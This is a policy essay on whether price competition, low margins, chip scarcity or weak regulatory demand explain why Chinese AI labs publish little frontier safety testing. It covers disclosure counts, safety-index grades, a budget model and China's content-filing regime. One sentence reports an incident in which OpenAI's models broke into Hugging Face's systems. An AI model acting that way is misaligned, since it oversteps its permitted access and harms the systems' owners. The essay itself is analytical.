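# Price wars, thin margins and scarce compute as limits on Chinese AI labs' safety spending

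## What the gap in safety work is and how it is measured

Chinese companies make some of the world's most widely used large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code. They publish far less than the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or act outside their operators' control. One possible reason is that since 2024 Chinese developers have sold access to their models very cheaply, given many models away and worked with few advanced chips, which may leave them little money or computing power for research that brings in no customers. Other possible reasons are different priorities, weak demand from customers and regulators, and a habit of keeping test results private. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, partly because nobody has measured the gap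 in money, as no Chinese developer appears to publish what it spends on safety.

### The developers and who pays for them

Nine companies matter most here. DeepSeek, Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad), Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun are startups, and Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are tech groups.

The tech groups pay for AI out of businesses that already make money. Alibaba has online retail and cloud computing, Tencent has games and messaging, ByteDance has advertising on its video apps, and Baidu has its search engine. The startups have no comparable businesses, and most rely on investors' money. Zhipu and MiniMax have also sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. DeepSeek is an exception because it belongs to High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm in Hangzhou. *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), a review of the year by the newsletter ChinaTalk, described DeepSeek's funding as "no-strings-attached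 hedge fund money", in contrast to its more capital-constrained rivals. By mid-2026 DeepSeek had also taken on outside investors, including Tencent.

Most of these companies publish open weights, the model parameters that anyone can then download, run and modify. According to ChinaTalk, nearly every notable Chinese model released in 2025 had open weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open models, notes that even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began releasing the weights of some flagships. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor how people use it and tighten the safeguards later. It can do neither once the model is running on other people's machines, so the testing it does before release matters most.

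### Frontier safety work and content compliance

"AI safety" covers two largely unrelated activities, and much confusion about Chinese labs comes from treating them as one.

Frontier safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable models through biological or cyber misuse, deception or loss of human control. One example is OpenAI's testing of its GPT-5.5 model, described in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. OpenAI gave the model 350 unpublished questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and compared its answers on other laboratory problems with those of PhD scientists. It also tested whether the model could carry out an attack from start to finish on 15 simulated computer networks. US and British government testers ran their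 own tests. OpenAI then classed the model's biological and cyber capabilities as "High" under its published policy, a level that calls for stronger safeguards. Such work requires specialists, outside contractors and a lot of computing time.

Content compliance is the testing and filtering, mostly of political and social content, that Chinese rules require before a public AI service launches. The company has to pass a security assessment, using the method in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, and file the service with regulators. The standard is officially voluntary, but regulators judge companies by it, and a company that falls short risks fines or the suspension of its service.

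Every Chinese developer with a public chatbot does some safety work, because it could not operate otherwise. That work need not cover biological weapons or deception. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks. If a company reports only that it evaluates its models for safety, it could mean either the required work or tests for frontier risks.

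### The SemiAnalysis count

The broadest attempt to measure what Chinese developers disclose came in autumn 2026 from SemiAnalysis, a California firm that researches the technology industry. As The Indian Express reported, the firm went through 857 models that the nine companies above had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. For 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, it found a published safety result that it could match to that specific model. Only nine, or 1.1 percent, had such a result at or before launch. For 813 it found no safety disclosure at all. (The remaining 13 presumably carried some statement about safety that fell short of a result.)

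These numbers depend heavily on the counting rule. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news account that gives more of the method, divides the 857 into 741 product models and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether the public could download its weights, then searched model cards (the fact sheets that accompany a release), launch notes and technical reports. To count, a document had to give a figure or a substantive finding about a named model, on subjects such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General assurances did not count. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models and is building internal risk-management systems,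 but this statement gives no result for any particular release, so it is not included in the 31.

SemiAnalysis also did not extend a flagship's result to smaller versions of the same model. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, that counts as one out of eight. This lowers the percentage, as does starting in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results. The share of recent Chinese flagships with some published safety result is therefore probably well above 3.6 percent. However, tests for toxicity, privacy and refusals all count, and a company may run them mainly to satisfy Chinese launch rules, so 31 is too high as a measure of frontier safety work.

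More direct evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Including variants and old models in the count cannot explain this result, since a single flagship model with such tests would have disproved it. Developers could still have published tests in a single area.

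Of the 31 results, 22 came out only after launch, when anyone could already download the models with open weights.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports with some of their major launches, but they also release small variants and updates, many of which would surely have no result of their own under the same counting rule. The 3.6 percent should therefore be compared with an unknown figure below 100. Arab 48 also reports the firm's warning against ranking companies by their percentages, because they name and number their variants differently. The count covers only what an outsider can verify, so a company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would score zero.

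### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute covers fewer companies in much more depth. Its latest assessment, from July 2026, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Institute staff collect public documents, benchmark results and press reports, and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies, though not every expert grades every area. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six areas into an overall score on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

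The table shows the overall results next to those of the previous edition, along with two of the six areas and the institute's count of technical safety papers.

| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | C+ | B- | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | C+ | C+ | 28 |
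| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | C+ | C | 40 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | D+ | C- | 9 |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | F | D- | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | F | D- | 4 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | D- | D | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | 0 |

The scores of all three Chinese companies are well below those of the three leading American companies, and they fell between editions. Small changes mean little. OpenAI lost a letter grade because of a 0.03-point difference, and the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions. DeepSeek's fall from 1.02 to 0.47 is too large to dismiss in that way.

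The grades by area are more informative than the totals. Zhipu and Alibaba each earned a C- for current harms, which covers benchmarks for harmful answers, the marking of AI-generated output and user privacy. Meta got a D-. On risk assessment, which covers whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, Zhipu and Alibaba both got an F. The evidence behind the F is thin because there was little to collect. The reviewers' file on DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max mentions no testing for biological or cyber risks. Zhipu had published a score of 43.2 percent for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI can find vulnerabilities in real software, but had presented it as a measure of skill, not risk. SemiAnalysis's findings, reached by a different method, agree with this.

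Chinese regulation probably raises the Chinese grades. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require, such as content labeling and incident reporting. In the 2026 edition, the institute wrote that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than any safety leadership of their own. The Index may also be biased against Chinese companies, because it rewards voluntary public commitments, which are typical of American companies. The institute concedes that Chinese companies may make fewer of these commitments because they deal with their regulators through other channels. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to correct for this, but it is hard to judge from the grades whether that was enough.

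Two features of the Index limit what it can show about money. It leaves out six of the nine Chinese developers, including three of the four tech groups. Companies outside China also got poor grades. France's Mistral came last, and xAI, which had published no safety papers, also failed in the same year that SpaceX bought it at a valuation of roughly $250 billion.

### Why the budgets are hidden, and what stands in for them

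Published company accounts normally report research and development as a total, without a separate line for safety. DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance are private and have no duty to publish full accounts. Even a company willing to report its safety spending would have trouble defining it, because the same training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to be polite and useful. An accountant could classify the cost as safety or as general development.

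American labs also disclose little about their safety staffing. The Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to answer the survey, reported "10+" in a unit it calls the Safety Center. The institute had asked about work such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and dangerous-capability testing. But Zhipu described the unit's job as immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, so its staff may do no frontier safety work.

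Without budget figures, researchers rely on proxies, which have different flaws. Published test results cover only what a company is willing to let outsiders check, so they miss private work. Zhipu, for example, told the institute that it has formal risk management for models in internal use, covering risks such as scheming and cyber-offense, and an unpublished strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. The institute could not verify either claim.

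Papers are easier to count, but the counts are harder to interpret. The figures in the table build on a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI labs. His collection covered publications up to July 2025 and did not include Chinese companies. The institute's staff added those companies themselves, so they may have missed Chinese-language work or papers written jointly with universities. Such omissions could not explain all of a gap of 46 to zero. But a paper count is higher for companies that encourage staff to publish, and it counts a study that took a month the same as one that took a year and thousands of chips.

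Safety frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. They are an interesting proxy for safety work because they cost little to write, taking a handful of people a few months. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have none, though all three have signed a Chinese industry pledge on AI security and safety. The expense of writing a framework is a weak excuse for lacking one. However, a framework also commits a company to expensive testing, and perhaps to holding back a model that rivals would release, so a company that cannot afford to keep those commitments might sensibly decline to make them.

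### Safety share and slack

Two quantities help to separate being poor from not caring. The safety share is spending on frontier safety work divided by all research and development spending; the same ratio works for staff or for compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. What outsiders see depends on more than this share. Roughly,

published safety work = R&D budget × safety share × work done per dollar × fraction published.

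Suppose, with invented figures, that one lab spends $5 billion a year on research and another spends $250 million, and that each gives 2 percent to frontier safety. The first has $100 million for safety and the second has $5 million, so the first could produce twenty times as much safety work even if both care about it equally. Two labs with the same budget and the same share would also look very different if one did not publish its results. Either situation could produce a gap in published work, so counts like SemiAnalysis's cannot show on their own what causes it.

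Slack is the money, staff or compute left after a lab has covered what it needs to stay in business and keep its models competitive. The strongest claim of the economic explanation is that Chinese labs have so little slack that their safety share falls toward zero, even where managers would like it higher. This claim is weak because it depends on what counts as "competitive". A lab in a race can always find a use for another thousand chips, so by its own account it may never have slack, however rich it becomes. A lack of slack would then excuse rich and poor labs alike, and could not explain why some spend less on safety than others.

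If a lack of means causes the gap, the cash-rich tech groups should do more frontier safety work than the startups, and a lab with a patient owner should do more than one struggling to raise its next funding round. A startup's safety work should grow after it raises a large sum, though hiring may delay this. Western labs' greater safety output should come mostly from bigger budgets, not from spending a larger share on safety. Proxies can help test each prediction, though sometimes only loosely.

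## The case that Chinese labs cannot afford safety work

People in China's AI industry say that scarcity hurts safety, though they mostly talk about chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects notes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Several people Graylin met there argued that US limits on chip sales leave labs with less for testing and evaluation, and that Washington would let Chinese labs have more computing power if safety were a real priority. Graylin summarized their reasoning as "resource-constrained labs are more likely to cut corners".

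They had an interest in saying so. The request Graylin heard most often from Chinese contacts was for the United States to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. He also gives no example of a test that a lab skipped because it lacked chips. They may still be right, though, and the argument is stronger when it starts with prices.

### From low prices to no safety team

Price competition cuts what labs earn. AI Proem's *Part II*, a newsletter essay on how Chinese labs make money, describes "a race to zero" driven by large platforms that give away software other companies want to sell. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao is free, so a startup that charges for a similar product will struggle to find users. Per-token prices for developers have also fallen steeply since 2024.

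Heavy use therefore brings in little money. The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (August 2026) reported that eight of the ten models that had processed the most tokens over the previous month on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, were Chinese. Yet Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories.

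Free weights then stop prices from recovering. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model and charge little more than the cost of the chips, because it didn't pay for the training. Some customers run the model themselves. Zhipu presumably earns nothing from Li Jianian, a Los Angeles entrepreneur interviewed by The Business Times, who runs its GLM-5.2 on a local server for some of the tasks he used to give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

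A lab that wanted to raise its prices would need a model clearly better than every free one, including its own last release. The Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) uses the term "DeepSeek death zone" for models that cost more than DeepSeek's for the same ability, or do less for the same price, and so have little chance of selling. The headline is about American companies, but Chinese startups face the same problem. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* gives the general rule that when products are nearly identical and customers can switch at no cost, "price competition grinds margins toward zero".

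One objection is that the labs chose to give their weights away. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach to some models as a business decision. So a company can keep its weights private. But a startup that did so alone would still face its rivals' free models and would lose the attention that open releases bring. The low prices come from choices that the labs made together and that no single lab can easily undo.

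Scarce chips also limit income. A lab needs more chips to serve more customers, so inference capacity becomes "the ceiling on revenue", as AI Proem puts it. The newsletter also heard that ByteDance had paid penalties for broken contracts to get chips that suppliers had promised to others, which left startups short. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an account of visits to most of the leading developers, found that all of them wanted more Nvidia chips and that the shortage was slowing their progress. Raising money cannot fully solve this problem. Any chip time a lab uses for safety experiments is unavailable for serving paying users or training its next model.

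The last step in the argument is that thin income and scarce chips explain the absence of safety work. The Reuters commentary *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025) called price wars, hardware constraints and slow adoption by business customers "profit killers", and cited forecasts that Alibaba's cloud business would have an operating margin of 9.2 percent in 2027, less than a quarter of Amazon's. According to Reuters, these pressures explain why most Chinese tech firms would rather sell practical applications quickly than spend larger sums on more capable AI. If they economise even on capability, which customers want, they seem likely to economise more on safety research, which hardly any customer pays for.

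There is some evidence that startups concentrate their efforts more narrowly than large companies do. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, compared vacancies at six companies. Startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly advertised for people to improve language models or build products on them, while Alibaba and ByteDance were also hiring for robotics and wearable devices. The researchers think large platform companies have more leeway for big research bets.

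This last step is still the weakest, because none of these accounts describes a Chinese lab that wanted a frontier safety team and gave it up for lack of money. Labs also protect some research that has no near-term buyer. Wu and colleagues note that Zhipu runs a unit called X-Lab to explore new model architectures, and AI Proem heard that labs short of resources would rather concentrate on research and leave the products to a partner. Safety work is at a further disadvantage because managers may not expect it to improve the next model. That is partly a judgement about what matters, although a shortage makes its consequences harsher.

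### A budget with a minimum team size

A small model shows how much of this is arithmetic. Let B be the money a lab can spend in a year: its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers) plus the capital it has raised for that year. Let s be the share of B that it spends on frontier safety work. B is slightly larger than the research budget, because sales and administration come out of it too, so s is slightly smaller than the safety share. Finally, let F be the lowest annual cost of a team that can do useful work, including its specialists, chips and outside contractors. The lab has a team only if

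s × B ≥ F, which is the same as s ≥ F / B.

Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous capabilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Its guess was that OpenAI would need about $25 million to do the same work itself, because companies pay higher salaries. The table uses these figures as a rough guide and sets F at $10 million, because Chinese salaries are probably lower than OpenAI's. All the table's figures are illustrative and describe no real company.

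| Illustrative lab | Gross profit it can spend on AI | Capital raised for the year | B | Safety money at s = 1% | Smallest s that pays for a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup in a lean year | $20 million | $280 million | $300 million | $3 million | 3.3% |
| Startup after a large raise | $50 million | $1.95 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | 0.5% |
| Tech group | $10 billion | none | $10 billion | $100 million | 0.1% |

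All three labs give safety the same 1 percent, but for the startup in its lean year that is too little to fund a team. If safety work had no minimum cost, a lab with a thirtieth of the money would do about a thirtieth of the work, but if there is a minimum, it may do none. This is the best point in favour of the economic explanation, because the Future of Life Institute found no safety papers from DeepSeek or Zhipu, and we would expect a few if safety work were proportional to money.

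In the model, low prices also do little direct damage. Suppose the startup earns $100 million in revenue in its lean year and spends $80 million serving customers. If it cuts prices by 20 percent and usage stays the same, its gross profit disappears. But B falls only from $300 million to $280 million, about 7 percent, because most of the money came from investors. A price war would hurt such a lab's safety budget mainly by discouraging investors from putting in the next $280 million. If investors keep funding the lab despite thin margins, low prices have little effect on that budget.

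Content compliance adds a fixed cost that weighs more on small companies. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a company filing a public AI service must submit a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and show that the model handles sensitive questions properly. A five-person startup faces the same requirements as Alibaba. If the lean-year startup set aside $3 million for "safety" of every kind and the filing cost $1 million, only $2 million would remain for frontier risks. The same filing cost would be negligible for the tech group.

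However, the thresholds in the last column are low. The lean-year startup could have a safety team if it spent 3.3 percent of its budget on one, so a lack of money leaves it without a team only if s, the share it spends on safety, is also small.

F also depends on what the lab wants to do. Original research, or trials that compare a model with expert virologists, may well need $10 million a year. Running existing tests on one flagship model costs much less, since others have already built many of the tools. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, for its own risk tests. If a few people could run basic tests for $1 million, that would be only a third of a percent of the lean-year startup's budget. It is plausible that a lab can't afford an ambitious research programme,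 but much less plausible that it can't afford a basic set of biological and cyber tests.

### The missing funders

An October 2026 essay in ChinaTalk also blames a lack of money, in this case from outside donors. The author used to live in Beijing and met many talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but there were only a handful of positions outside a poorly funded doctoral track. The essay concludes that the main bottleneck is "not ideological but material". Donors in the United States and Britain pay for independent research groups and for young researchers' first years in the field, but China has almost no such donors.

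Chinese charities received roughly $21 billion in donations in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States, about 27 times as much. One writer estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety is between $250 million and $600 million a year, and expects it to be well over $1 billion by next year, after companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The Next Web reported that Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has described a recent increase in its funding as a one-off surge.

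These totals suggest that Chinese donors would give little to AI safety even if they were as interested in it as Western donors. The Western estimate is 0.04 to 0.11 percent of American giving, and the same share of China's $21 billion is $9 million to $23 million a year, enough to pay for about one team of the size that Astral Codex Ten imagined inside OpenAI. The true share is lower, because some of the Western money comes from outside the United States.

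Differences in wealth explain only part of the gap in giving between China and America. By the Forbes figures in the ChinaTalk essay, China's 539 billionaires have $2.2 trillion between them, and America's 989 have $8.4 trillion, about four times as much. The gap in donations is 27-fold. The essay attributes much of the remaining gap to two laws and to public distrust of charities after a series of scandals.

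ChinaFile's *How are NGOs in China Faring under the New Law?* (2017) dates China's Charity Law to September 2016. The law clarified the legal status and tax incentives of domestic charities. In return, charities must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and Article 4 puts their work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poor regions, but did not want charities to set their own political agenda.

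Chinese law does not appear to forbid gifts to AI safety, and scientific research received about 10 percent of donations in 2023. But the law encourages donors to choose causes that the state already approves of, and health and education together received 62 percent. Companies supplied 77 percent of Chinese donations, whereas individuals supplied 67 percent of American ones. The American AI safety field grew up in a setting where, in the words of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast about a two-week visit, "a few weird people convince one wealthy patron". A corporate donations office is less likely to take a risk on such an unusual cause.

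Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, which took effect in January 2017, a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a research associate at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits went from receiving 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad before the law to receiving the same share from within China in the years after it. The ChinaTalk author doubts that Beijing would permit large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks.

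The work falls instead to the state and the universities. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the half year before May 2024. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60 a month, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, which used a database kept by Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in China. The podcast's host estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produced between 50 and a few hundred a month. The papers vary in quality, but researchers can evidently publish a good deal without private donors.

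Public money has been a poorer substitute for independent testers. Shanghai AI Lab builds its own models while evaluating other developers' models, and Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's unreleased model.

A lack of outside funders explains little about safety spending inside companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for their own safety teams, and a Chinese company could do the same even if the country had no safety charities. In the budget model, missing donors leave B unchanged but raise F, because a Chinese lab has fewer trained people to hire and no local equivalent of METR to engage, so it has to build more of the expertise itself. It may also feel less pressure from outside critics, which would lower s. A rich company could still pay the higher F, so missing donors are a better explanation for the scarcity of independent research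 than for a tech group's lack of a safety team.

### Four predictions

The argument from prices and chips is about companies, so we can test it against their behaviour. Suppose that s is about the same everywhere and that labs differ mainly in what they can spend.

Richer Chinese firms should then do more frontier safety work than poorer ones, since the tech group in the table needs only 0.1 percent of its budget for a team. If a real group of that size does no such work, its s must be tiny, and neither the price war nor investors' doubts can excuse it. If richer firms do more safety work, wealth may not be the reason, because a large group also has more to lose from a scandal.

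If price pressure limits safety work, a lab sheltered from it should do more safety work than similar labs that depend on revenue. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate because High-Flyer backs it, and Wu and colleagues found only one sales job among its 47 vacancies. But High-Flyer's money does not exempt DeepSeek from export controls. If DeepSeek does little safety work, price pressure is a less likely cause, but chip shortages remain a possible one.

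The cleanest test is whether safety work grows after a lab raises a large sum, since this compares the lab with its own past under the same founders and regulators. Because a team has a minimum size, the growth should come as a jump. In the table, the lab goes from $3 million in the lean year, too little for a team, to $20 million after the large raise, enough for two. If no jump came even a year or two later, the lab may have needed the money for chips, as defenders of the economic explanation could say, but spending none of the new money on safety would still be a choice about s.

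Finally, if the economic explanation is right, Western labs with budgets similar to those of Chinese labs should spend a similar share on safety. That share may rise with wealth, because a lab might fund safety only after it has paid for a competitive model. A larger share at OpenAI would therefore be compatible with the economic explanation, and only a comparison between labs with similar budgets would show whether Chinese managers value safety less. OpenAI and Anthropic are also unusual among American companies, and The Cognitive Revolution's host thinks much of the reported safety gap between American and Chinese companies would disappear without them.

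## The case that priorities and weak demand explain the gap

A Chinese lab with money to spare could still do little frontier safety work, because hardly anyone rewards it for doing more. Developers choose models on price and ability, regulators focus mainly on content, and the government wants AI to raise economic growth. If these incentives explain the gap, a richer lab would spend its extra money on better models, and the share it spends on safety would stay close to zero.

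### Catching up before safety

In *The Z.ai Playbook*, a 2025 interview, the hosts of ChinaTalk asked Zixuan Li, who directs product and generative AI strategy at Zhipu (Z.ai), how the company thought about people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Li answered that not many people at Z.ai were looking into this "because our model's capabilities are not there yet". Li said the company could work on making its model less addictive once it had one as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, but it had to chase the best closed models first. Li studied AI safety at MIT, so ignorance of the field cannot explain this answer.

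Li also gave an engineering reason. A model's behaviour can change sharply between versions, so a safeguard trained into the current model may be useless in the next one. A lab that releases a new version every few months would have to keep redoing the work.

In 2024 Zhipu wanted a high place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers, and it came between sixth and ninth. In 2025 it turned to coding and to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, because these have more economic value. Li said that business customers who buy access to a model weigh its performance against its price. A published test for biological risk would not have raised Zhipu's place on Chatbot Arena or won it those customers.

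Emotional dependence is only one kind of harm, but a lonely user can become attached to a chatbot that is far less capable than GPT-5, so the excuse fits it badly. In the same interview, Li said that Zhipu had trained GLM-4.6 for role-playing, partly so that its characters would show more emotion, and that people were using it on character-chat apps. The company was therefore improving the skill most likely to cause attachment while few of its staff studied the result. Li's claim can be tested, because it implies that more people at Zhipu should be working on dependence once its models match GPT-5.

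The reasoning works better for frontier risks. A model that knows too little virology to help an expert won't help a terrorist much either, and OpenAI ties stronger safeguards to higher levels of capability. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, similarly proposes a "45-degree line" on which safety should rise in step with capability. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, thinks this implies that there is little point in building strong safeguards against abilities that models don't yet have. But when Concordia AI scored 47 leading models on capability and safety, the open-weight models, most of them Chinese, tended to fall below the line.

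Labenz heard another argument during his visit to China in July 2026, or at least inferred it from what startups did. By the time a Chinese startup reaches a given level of ability, OpenAI and Anthropic have had models at that level on the market for about nine months, by his estimate, and many people have already tried to misuse them. If nothing terrible has happened, the startup can assume that its own release is safe enough. Labenz compares this with Meta's thinking when it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and he thinks events have so far proved Meta right.

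However, a model's clean record while its developer monitors it is weak evidence that a model released with open weights will be safe. The argument also depends on the leading labs' record staying clean, and Labenz points out that American labs have begun to report serious incidents. In one, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If Chinese startups base their decisions on the leaders' experience, such incidents should make them more careful.

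Being behind may excuse a lab for not having expensive safeguards, but it is a poor excuse for skipping basic biological and cyber tests, because a lab cannot know its model is too weak to be dangerous without testing it. The excuse is also temporary. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a discussion from July 2026, a Zhipu co-founder told Elon Musk that China would match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed the US government, by the end of the year. IAPS, an American think tank, put the date at February 2027.

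American AI companies that trail the leaders behave somewhat like Chinese ones. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute put xAI and Meta in the same lower tier as the Chinese companies it graded. Neither xAI nor Meta is short of money or subject to export controls, so trailing the leaders seems to affect safety practices separately from a lack of money. This evidence covers only two companies, and Meta at least has a safety policy and tests its models.

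### What the internet regulator tests

Content compliance centres on a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Since 2023, any generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to complete this filing.

1. The company works out which procedure applies. According to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells compliance services, a company must file if it developed, fine-tuned or hosts the model itself. If its app only calls a model that has already passed, it registers the app instead, which Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) describes as a matter for the CAC's local offices.
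2. The company assembles its test material. This includes the list of blocked keywords, which it must update every week, and at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update every month. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and national heroes.
3. It runs the tests and writes the safety assessment report. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk.
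4. It gives the provincial CAC office the report and access to the service, usually through an API. If the provincial officials approve, the national CAC does its own review. The whole review typically takes two to five months.
5. The CAC adds the service to a public register, and the company must display the model's name and filing number.

The service's algorithm needs another filing with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), writing for the law firm Fangda Partners in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe this as a "dual filing". According to AppInChina, the CAC had filed 988 generative AI services and registered 598 apps by the end of June 2026, up from 796 and 481 in February.

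Experts have disagreed about how much power this gives the regulator. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who cited lawyers who had found that many firms only needed to register, with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who wrote that officials were treating registration more like a licence. Sheehan has since told ChinaTalk that the early approvals were in effect licences but have become more like registration. He said companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules.

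The national standard behind the tests is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, twelve are commercial violations or harm to other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Companies must write at least 2,000 questions in total, with at least 50 for each values or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. The minimums for individual risks total 1,130 questions, of which 850, or 75 percent, are about values or discrimination. Companies can divide the remaining 870 or more as they like.

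The standard has no category for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. If a model explained in neutral scientific language how to grow a dangerous virus, an assessor could mark the answer only under a broad heading, such as endangering national security or content that other laws prohibit. The standard includes some technical security, such as checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), but these do more to protect the service from attackers than to protect the public from the model.

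Sheehan's account is consistent with the standard. He called the regime burdensome and said it took up many employee hours, the "overwhelming majority" of them spent on political and social content. He expects the CAC to add cyber tests as Chinese models get better at hacking.

The worst risks also arise outside the rules' main focus. Labenz's impression is that China regulates the services companies offer to the public, and that officials expect other businesses to build regulated services on published weights. People he met argued that models with trillions of parameters are too big for an unstable individual to run at home. They also felt that the government could force a dangerous model off Chinese cloud services and websites. Labenz finds this plausible inside China, but no other government could do the same. A lab therefore faces little pressure from the CAC to check whether its weights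 might help an attacker abroad.

A CAC campaign against abuses of AI in mid-2026 gives a small sign that Chinese developers add safeguards when the regulator asks for them. According to the CAC's notice on the first phase, relayed by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other products that broke the rules. The notice praised several developers for changes they had made. MiniMax was now detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, Zhipu had built a model to moderate text and images, and DeepSeek had added checks for abnormal data when it collects and prepares training material. MiniMax's safeguard comes close to frontier safety work, and Sheehan said the company had to add it. Nobody outside the company has shown how well it works, but a startup found the means to build it once the regulator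 wanted it.

### The market for compliance

The filing regime has created an industry of sellers who prepare filings for AI companies. A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student startup and messaged sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The sellers quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a full generative AI filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the CAC to take about four months, and offered a full refund if the CAC rejected the filing. A failed application could stretch the process to a year.

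More formal firms sell services beyond paperwork. RealAI offers attack testing, content filtering and monitoring after launch. It also publishes research on loss of control, but it would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has. BotSmart tests models for "ideological alignment". Baidu, ByteDance and the games company NetEase sell similar services, often as extensions of their cybersecurity products. Zhipu has said publicly that it uses NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before releasing a model, which suggests that at least one startup pays for frontier testing whose results outsiders do not see.

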